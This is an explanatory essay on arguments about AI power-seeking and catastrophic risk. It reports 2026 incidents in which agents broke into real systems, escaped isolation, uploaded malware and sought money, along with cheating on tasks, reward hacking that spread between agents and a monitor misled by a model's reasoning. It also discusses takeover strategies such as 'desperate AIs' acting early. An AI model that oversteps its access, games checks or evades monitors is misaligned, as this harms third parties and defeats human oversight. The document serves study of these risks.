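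Bales and colleagues treat the power-seeking argument as showing that catastrophe is plausible, not as proving that it will happen, and they report little consensus about how likely it is. Müller and Cannon's work suggests the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop motives like ours. Bales and colleagues reply that intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without questioning their own goals.

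They also discuss the objection that humans design AI systems and can build safe ones, especially since causing a catastrophe would be bad for business. They reply that developers often don't get the behaviour they intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points without finishing the race. In another, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places with no monsters, where the shields were useless. Both examples show how a system can learn the wrong goal, but neither system sought power over anyone.

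Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are likely to have. If developers will only ever produce a few unusual goals, it doesn't matter whether most possible goals favour acquiring resources. They also say the assumption that AI will have goals at all deserves more scrutiny. Carlsmith thinks goals are so useful for complex work that they may emerge in training even if nobody intends it, while Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals.

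### What agents did in 2026

Researchers can now cite real incidents instead of relying on toy examples. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

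In the most worrying incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model also tried to get money for something it needed, and when that failed, it found a way to do without. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, so this is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Its persistence after the failure is also typical of an agent rather than a tool.

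Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested whether this explained its behaviour by rerunning the model from points in the original record with some of the evidence changed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

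The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in its own security tests, where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

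Other companies' models also break rules, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, which counts somewhat against Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build.

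Misunderstood instructions can't explain all of this. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of security tasks. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Cheating can also spread between agents without anyone planning it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This is relevant to Carlsmith's argument, which concerns the combined effect of many systems, but copying a shortcut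 is very different from conspiring to take power.

In most of these cases, the model used forbidden means to pursue a goal that people had given it. Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents, or attempts to evade oversight. The cases are good evidence that agents adopt subgoals nobody gave them, but weak evidence that they have final goals of their own. Carlsmith's argument requires only the subgoals, since an agent can seek power to complete an assigned task. But none of the four incidents shows a model trying to keep its access after the task or to gain lasting power over people.

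The evidence on hiding is more mixed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overstepping and deception. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic has seen models pursue motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. These simulated cases come closest to undirected goals, though researchers built the situations.

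Even a model that isn't trying to hide can be hard to catch. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude wrongly that everything was simulated. Newer models do better in a simulated version of the test, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its successors about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

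## The argument that a few superhuman skills are enough

Carlsmith's argument requires an AI to outperform humans only at some tasks that bring power. His examples resemble a list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which part of the narrow-skill view also came from.

### From superpowers to crucial capabilities

Bostrom gave the name "cognitive superpowers" to extreme ability at any of six tasks. Each would help an AI that was trying to take control of the world:

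- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for gaining support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money and hardware, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for building military force
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

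Bostrom thought that AIs might have very different mixes of these skills, and that an AI with one could use it to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant added that an extremely persuasive AI could get human researchers to help it, and that an AI good at hacking or business could raise the money to hire them.

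Each of these routes also requires some ordinary competence. The participant assumed that the rich AI could persuade people about as well as a human can, and that an AI earning money from its inventions would have "some basic ability to navigate the economy". An AI that could only hack might steal a fortune but not know how to use it to hire people.

In 2026, OpenAI's models used their skill at hacking to gain access that their developers had tried to withhold, much as Bostrom had expected, though on a small scale. OpenAI was testing the models' security skills with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Because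 these models were general agents, the incident doesn't show that a program with only the hacking skill would have got out.

Bostrom had asked what would let an AI dominate the world, and in 2018 Sotala asked for the minimum that would be enough. Sotala imagined a "dumb" AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover, and warned that people watching for superintelligence might miss it. Sotala's main examples of crucial capabilities are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and a combination of lesser abilities might be just as dangerous. This also answers the common criticism that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI could be dangerous without being superhuman on all of them.

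Sotala also lowered the level of advantage that counts as dangerous. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage has to be enough to dominate the world, while Sotala's major strategic advantage only has to be "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that destroyed itself while killing most of humanity would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

The lower level matters because an AI might have good reason to act before it is ready. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today. In two years it would have a 60% chance if no rival AI had moved first, but it thinks there is a 90% chance that one will. Waiting therefore gives it a 6% chance, so it has better odds if it acts now. The attempt will probably fail, but it could still be catastrophic. Sotala calls a world with many such systems "the wars of the desperate AIs".

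Sotala dropped the requirement for superhuman breadth but kept the one for agency. The AIs in these scenarios have their own goals and choose when to turn against their creators. In one scenario the AI stays confined and only advises Google on strategy, but even there its code secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Crucial capabilities therefore support the narrow-skill view only if a person can supply the goal instead. Sotala mentions that a person with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal, but that person would already have the weapons. Someone with a superhuman tool and no arsenal would need the tool's skill to make up for the lack of weapons.

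### How uneven AI is in late 2026

The best models are now far better than most experts at mathematics and computer security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

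The same models still fail at a lot of ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

These weak areas are improving quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The unevenness may therefore be temporary.

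Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. They limit the result to between −3 and 3 so that a few extreme scores don't swamp the rest:

z = (x − μ) / σ

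Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − average z)² ]

A model has a J of 0 if its ability relative to people is the same on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tasks.

| Model | Competition mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
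| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more at the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. They expect AI's abilities to stay uneven.

The index also caps z at 3, so a model slightly above that cap at hacking gets the same score as one far above it. For anyone worried about narrow skills, the full list of uncapped scores would be more useful than J.

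In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives several reasons why AI abilities might stay uneven. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, since it may take years to find out whether it worked. Some jobs also depend on information that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but a university's grants manager has to know which guidance is out of date and which colleague to phone for an exception. Models are also easier to use where nobody is trying to trick them, so a research group can use them more easily than an army can. And a lot of work is physical, including the tinkering that keeps a chemistry laboratory running.

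Toner's reasons suggest that, of Sotala's three crucial capabilities, AI would become superhuman at cyberwarfare first, and this does seem to be what happened. Finding flaws in software is close to an ideal task for AI, because the material is text and a test can show whether a flaw is real. Biological warfare involves laboratory work, and manipulating a whole society is hard to practise or check.

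Toner allows that progress may be fast or harmful. AI could eventually outperform people at nearly everything and cause upheaval before then, because the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who is ready. Toner also accepts that AI may close its own gaps by automating AI research, as some people expect.

Transformer expected the first AI harms to whole societies to come from systems that are mediocre outside one dangerous area. The leading models of December 2026 don't fit that description very well. A model that matches professionals on two freelance projects in five is uneven, but hardly mediocre at everything outside its best subject. If one of these models causes the first such harm, Transformer will have been right that AI didn't need to match people at everything, but wrong about how narrow the system would be.

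### The weakest-link objection

Skill at one part of a plan may achieve little if the rest of the plan fails. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, "rarely rely on a single narrow skill" because they also require reasoning and knowledge of several subjects. They think a system with very uneven skills might depend on people for what it can't do well, which would make it less likely to escape human control than a generally competent one.

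Coey's *On Jaggedness* makes a similar point with the O-ring model from economics. If a plan works only when every step succeeds, the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they did for Carlsmith's six premises, so one unlikely step makes the whole plan unlikely.

Suppose an invented plan consists of a design step, a planning step and some work by hand:

| | Design | Planning | Work by hand | Whole plan |
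|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Person alone | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Each doing what it does best | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The AI is nearly perfect at design, but it fails about nine times in ten when working alone because it's clumsy. The person is good with their hands but can't produce the design. Together they succeed three times in four, about 21 times as often as the person alone. The weakest-link objection is therefore strong when the AI works alone, but much weaker when it works with someone who has the skills it lacks. Toner calls such pairs "centaurs" and expects them to matter for a long time if AI's skills stay uneven.

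The example assumes that the AI and the person can combine their skills without any loss. In practice, the person might misread the design or trust it when it is wrong. The example also assumes that they know which of them is better at each step, that the AI will help, that they get one attempt, and that nobody tries to stop them. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot.

If failed attempts at the handwork used few resources and went unnoticed, the AI could keep trying. With ten independent attempts at that step, its chance of completing the whole plan alone would rise from 9% to about 61%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and someone who fails because they lack the right equipment will probably fail again.

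A longer plan is less likely to succeed, with or without the AI. If we add seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success whoever does it, the chance that the whole plan succeeds falls from 75% to 16% for the person with the AI, and from 4% to less than 1% for the person alone. The AI still makes the person about 21 times as likely to succeed, but the plan will probably fail. The uplift can therefore be large while the risk from any one attempt is small.

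The AI also has to supply the skill the person lacks. If it helped only with planning and raised the person's 0.90 to 1, their overall chance would still be 4%. This is a problem for any argument that moves straight from "superhuman" to "dangerous", because how far a tool exceeds human experts matters less than whether it removes the user's main obstacle.

Weak links can also disappear suddenly. Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (2025) uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can make many new uses possible at once. In the example above, a later model that improved only at the handwork, from 0.10 to 0.80, would have a 75% chance of finishing the whole plan without a human partner, up from 9%. Someone who tracked only whether the model could finish the plan might see little progress for years and then a sudden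 jump.

Mollick's examples of bottlenecks include clinical trials and official approval for new medicines, which limit how much AI can speed up legitimate research. An attacker would not wait for either, so AI's slow effect on medicine is only weak evidence that it would be slow to help with an attack.

People can also choose plans that avoid AI's weaknesses. Coey expects companies to redesign jobs around tasks that AI does reliably, making it "superhumanly agentic" across sequences of those tasks even though it fails elsewhere. An attacker could do the same. The world would be safe only if every sufficiently harmful plan contained a step that was difficult for both the AI and its user. Morris and colleagues argue that a model without a minimum of memory or planning ability is unlikely to have much effect, however good it is at mathematics, but the leading models passed that minimum some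 time ago.

### Why the dangerous level of skill keeps moving

The probabilities in the table also depend on the target's defences, as Sotala noted about biological weapons. A mediocre hacker could get into a hospital that hasn't updated its software for ten years, but one that installs every security update within hours might be safe from everyone except an attacker who could find previously unknown flaws.

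Defenders can use the same skill. If they run a model on their own software and fix every flaw it can find, an attacker with the same model gains much less. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. It also warns that insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance have persisted for decades. To benefit, defenders need people available to repair the flaws they find.

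Narrow skills can also give attackers the advantage. Morris and colleagues worry that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could expose power grids or banks before their defences are ready. Toner wants people to work hard now on AI for biological and cyber defence. Defenders could reasonably wait for better tools if all of AI's abilities improved together, but if progress is jagged, defence might be one of the areas that lag.

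A developer's own safeguards are another defence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's skill would give the same result for both products, but an attacker would face very different obstacles with each. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on regulation, Anthropic's chief executive argues more generally that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them (Amodei, 2026).

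### Which view developers' safety frameworks follow

The leading companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, which list dangerous skills and set a threshold for each. Morris and colleagues say these frameworks focus on detecting "spikes" in critical abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons. This is broadly the narrow-skill approach, since a model can cross a threshold without being good at everything else.

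The wording of the thresholds complicates this. The table below paraphrases Anthropic's 2024 thresholds for weapons and AI research, as reported in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra.

| Area | The model can... | Does this require agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make or use such weapons | No |
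| Cybersecurity | find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step | Yes |
| AI research | independently do complex research that usually takes human expertise | Yes |

The weapons threshold fits the narrow-skill view almost exactly. It describes a person with a goal and a model that supplies missing knowledge, so a model could meet it by answering questions. The other two thresholds require some agency. A model that excelled at explaining software flaws but needed a person to direct every step would not meet the cybersecurity definition, even if it made thousands of criminals more effective. OpenAI also has a lower "High" threshold, so its safeguards might still apply to such a model.

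Anthropic has since changed both of its thresholds. In May 2026 it revised the one for *novel* chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would better match the threat it was concerned about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers an updated threshold for automating AI research, a skill that might be used to produce the others. Anthropic now includes its thresholds in its recommendations for the whole industry and pairs each with the protections it thinks every developer would need.

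The companies also treat agency as a separate danger. The first threat Anthropic assesses in the August report is a model acting on its own harmful aims in a high-stakes setting. It concludes that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" in its current models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. Amodei also separates the two, and says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

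The frameworks use the narrow-skill view to decide which abilities to test, and the agency view to decide much of what to do about models that might act on their own. None of the three thresholds in the table requires a model to be general.

Monitoring what models do also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that in August, when Astra was approaching the Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs.

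## Whether superhuman skill can be supplied without a general agent

The narrow-skill view assumes that a system can have a dangerous skill without being a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to outperform people at every task they do without anyone building a single system with open-ended goals of its own.

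If Drexler is right, people could refuse to build general agents without giving up what AI can do. But anyone with access could then use superhuman skills of every kind, which is what the narrow-skill camp fears. Drexler accepts this, and thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is fairly tractable, while his account draws attention to what people might choose to do with them.

### How comprehensive AI services would work

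In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task. It receives a request, spends limited time and computing power on it, returns a result and stops. Language translation is one of his main examples. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use them only to turn one text into another. Drexler argues that training it harder would make it more focused, because effort spent on anything else, including plans for world domination, would lower its score.

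The collection is comprehensive because one of its services develops new ones. If no existing service can do a task, a user can request one that can. The development service then identifies what the user wants, combines existing components or trains new ones, and tests the result. The collection as a whole can therefore learn to do any task, although no single service can learn them all.

In Drexler's model, AI improvement is spread across research and development, as it is in other industries, rather than coming from one agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program and uses its added intelligence for the next rewrite. One tool finds a better training method, another finds a better network design, and developers use both to build the next generation of tools, including the ones that do the research. The finished products don't need to change themselves. Self-driving cars already work this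 way. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, their manufacturer collects more than eleven years of driving experience, trains new software on it, and tests the software before any car receives it.

Such a car is also an agent, so Drexler does expect agents to be built. He treats them as one kind of product among many, and expects useful ones to have limited tasks. But he rejects the assumption that general ability has to come as one agent with open-ended goals.

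### Designing a drug with services

Drexler sketches a general system for engineering design and separately discusses medical research. Together they suggest how a company might develop, for example, a blood-pressure pill that doesn't make patients cough:

1. A conversational service discusses the request with the company's researchers and asks about things they left out, such as whether people with kidney disease will take the pill.
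2. Another service turns their answers into precise requirements.
3. A design service proposes molecules, simulates their effects, scores them against the requirements and tries again. It saves useful results in a shared library.
4. Independently developed services propose rival designs and look for flaws in the leading one.
5. If no service can predict damage to the kidneys, the development service builds one.
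6. People decide whether to pay for laboratory work and whether to begin trials on patients. A service that predicts what people would object to points them to the doubtful parts of the plan.
7. Once patients are taking the pill, monitoring services collect reports of side effects, and developers use these to improve the tools.

Drexler contrasts this kind of system with an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources or kidnaps people to experiment on. In the system of services, no component has the task of curing cancer. The design service's task ends when it outputs a molecule, so a kidnapping would not help complete it.

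A service could still mislead people if developers trained it on the wrong measure. Suppose an advisory service can either describe an excellent plan honestly or exaggerate the merits of a worse one:

| Advice | Value if the company follows it | Chance that it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent plan, described honestly | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Worse plan, exaggerated | 70 | 90% | 63 |

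Training an advice service for the best expected outcome would favour exaggeration. Drexler would instead train it only on the value of its advice if the client follows it, so that training doesn't reward persuasiveness. He warns that competition could undo this, because a developer whose income depends on popular advice has a reason to make the advice appealing.

### The dangers that would remain

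Drexler thinks services would mostly remove the danger of a system that seeks power for open-ended goals, at least until somebody builds such a system. They might also make it harder for one system to dominate the others. Bostrom's cognitive superpowers require an ability far beyond that of the rest of the world combined. If many organisations have equally good hacking services, they all have what Drexler calls a supercapability without any of them having a superpower. This is a good reply to fears of a single AI taking over, but it is less helpful against a group that wants to cause damage, because the group can do so without being more capable than everyone else.

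Drexler says that his model "brings ample risks". Criminals and hostile states could use the services, and companies could sell harmful products that people find hard to resist. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent, though nobody designed them to. The 2026 experiments in which agents copied a teammate's successful cheat are a mild example of unplanned behaviour spreading through a group.

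The services would also make general agents easier to build. Drexler expected someone to build one unless others prevented it, and hoped that superhuman security services would be ready first. The researcher Wei Dai questioned whether there would be any time to prepare, because as soon as a good planning service existed, someone could connect it to a service that carries out plans and give both access to the internet.

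Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report, replied that this combination would still differ from the agent Drexler had in mind. Any dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, where people could look for them, instead of hidden inside the system. That is an advantage only if somebody reads the plan before the other service carries it out.

### Why critics expected agents to win

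The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older than Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in 2011, using Google Maps as his example. Google Maps calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. An agent would calculate the same route and then drive there. Karnofsky thought developers could usually separate the two steps and stop after the first.

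Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that such tools would last. People want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute. Waiting for a person to approve each step also limits how fast a process can go. If people account for a share h of the time, and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If human work takes up half of a process's time, the process can never become more than twice as fast, however good the AI is. A trading firm that keeps people in every decision will lose to one that doesn't. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first contributed a lot, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

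Drexler agrees that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as firing defensive missiles, but expects people to keep the strategic ones. This works when strategic decisions take up a small share of the total time. If a drug takes four years to develop and the directors spend two weeks of that choosing between plans, replacing them would save only about 1% of the time. But if AI reduces the rest of the work to four weeks, the directors' two weeks become a third of the total, so the pressure to replace them grows as AI improves. Drexler suggests that they could choose quickly from a menu of excellent options, but such quick choices would provide little oversight.

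Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study can learn more from less, much as doctors can end a trial early once the answer is clear. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has learned when not to act. But many of Gwern's "actions" happen inside a computation, such as deciding which part of a picture to examine. These can make a system more capable without giving it any goal in the outside world, so the argument falls well short of showing that tools will start seeking power.

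The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. To write the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a lot of background knowledge. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

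If services divided up the work, something would have to coordinate them. Ngo points out that an overseer able to combine services for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow long-term plans. It could then be the general agent that the model was supposed to avoid. Ngo also expects companies to remove people who no longer improve on the AI's decisions. A company might start with an AI that advises its chief executive, then stop needing the executive, and finally leave the AI to pursue a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

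Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than an agent would. He would still direct most technical research at agents, because reducing a larger risk can do more good. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half.

Because structured collections of services need less data and computing power, Shah expected them to come first and integrated systems to overtake them on one task after another. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Integration would also make the services harder to inspect, since people could no longer see what passed between them.

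In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) found Drexler's account more persuasive. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and they might do the same with intelligence. But he was unsure how a specialised service would handle a problem with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, and whether agents might be easier to train. He also expected pressure to build agents if they were more effective, and couldn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

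### Whether hard problems require goal-directed search

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can keep agency out of a highly skilled system. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

Their reason is that solving a hard and unfamiliar problem already involves much of what an agent does. A translator can rely on millions of earlier translations, but the designer of the first working fusion power station has no example to copy. The designer has to imagine the result, work out which steps might lead to it, notice when one fails and look for another way. If developers reward an AI for succeeding at long tasks of this kind, they strengthen its tendency to keep going and get around obstacles, some of which will be restrictions people imposed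 deliberately.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite two early cases. OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. They remark that a tool that could plan its own escape would no longer be just a tool.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that doesn't require the AI to have drives of its own. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan to cut its electricity bill using the company's existing resources. The tool is one of the best of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it control the heating and lighting. This could be honest advice, and the company might well take it.

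Ngo replies that people are a misleading guide to how much agency a task needs. Human intelligence evolved in creatures that had to pursue their own goals, so an AI might outperform us at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic. People have spread across the planet but have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because our abilities are better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. The opposite could be true of an AI. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AIs have met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected.

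Ngo accepts that this reassurance has a limit, because a capable enough system might be able to take over the world even if that wasn't what it did best. His argument is about the first AIs that can do groundbreaking science, which might arrive before systems that capable.

Evidence from current models is hard to interpret. In the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, which fits Ngo's view, but one model persisted after a setback, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's. Developers train these models to work as agents, however, so the persistence may come from that training rather than from skill itself. A better test would train two models to the same level in a difficult science, reward only one for completing long tasks, and compare how they respond to restrictions.

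### Scientist AI and narrow agents

Bengio and colleagues want to design agency out from the start. Their Scientist AI has a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Instead of relying on the most likely theory, it weighs all of them:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

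Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software update at a hospital, and there are two theories about how the hospital's network works. The first has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance that the update will cause a breakdown. The second has a probability of 30% and implies a 50% chance. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and might allow the update.

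Scientist AI acts as a guardrail when it checks what an agent proposes to do. Bengio and colleagues also want it to help human scientists and to support research on building more intelligent AI safely.

Several features are meant to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world, so training doesn't reward it for manipulating people to make a prediction come true. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. The training data also separates claims from facts. If a company has declared its product safe, the data records only that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Users can also ask what would happen if the predictor didn't exist, which matters for events like elections, where publishing a forecast could change the result.

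Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power brings the predictor closer to it. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that deception and power-seeking should become less of a threat if growing capability goes into explanation instead of open-ended agency.

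A team that includes Bengio formalizes the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that a predictor trained this way can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself, though people could still use it as part of an agentic system.

For work that requires action, Bengio and colleagues suggest weakening the agent. Developers could restrict its knowledge to one field, limit what it can do, or prevent it from planning far ahead. An agent that controls the heating in a warehouse, for instance, might know only about temperatures and energy prices, adjust only the heaters, and plan one day at a time. It would have no reason to prevent someone from switching it off next week, because its plans would not extend that far. These limits do less to prevent misuse, since a hacking agent that understood only software and planned one hour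 ahead could still do a lot of damage.

### Hidden agency, competition and misuse

A predictor might contain something like an agent even if nobody intended it. To predict how an expert planner will respond to a problem, it has to work out what a good plan would be. Gwern considered this worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training their predictor to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. But a real neural network only approximates the ideal predictor, and it is hard to tell whether the approximation is good enough on the rare questions where a misleading answer would do great harm.

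Predictions can also have bad effects without any hidden goal. Navigation apps recommend routes to so many drivers that they can change the traffic they predict. Gwern notes that residents of Los Angeles and other places regularly accuse the apps of making traffic worse.

Competition is a more immediate problem. A company that uses only predictors will work more slowly than a rival whose agents act on their own, and its caution won't protect anyone from the rival's agents. Bengio and colleagues plan for this by proposing the guardrail for societies that build agents anyway. A guardrail is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents, though it still delays some actions and blocks some harmless ones.

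None of this prevents misuse. The predictor's operators could add a guardrail that withholds dangerous answers, but anyone who controlled the whole system could remove it. Scientist AI is therefore mainly a response to the agency view, and if it worked perfectly, it would be the kind of superhuman tool that the narrow-skill camp worries about.

### What companies have built

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published the first paper on GPT-2. Language models then developed in a way he hadn't expected.

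| Forecast | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems will together provide general ability | Drexler | Single general models provide most of it, often with the help of specialised tools |
| Broad AI services will come before general agents | Drexler | They did, but only by a few years |
| General agents will offer little extra value | Drexler | The leading companies sell them |
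| Users will prefer agents to tools | Gwern | Companies have found a large market for agents, but many people still use AI only to answer questions |
| Integrated systems will overtake collections of services | Shah | This has largely happened with language, although agents still rely on separate tools and monitors |

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had imagined separate systems for separate jobs, but one model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified general system would be too complex, though he didn't think the evidence was decisive. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

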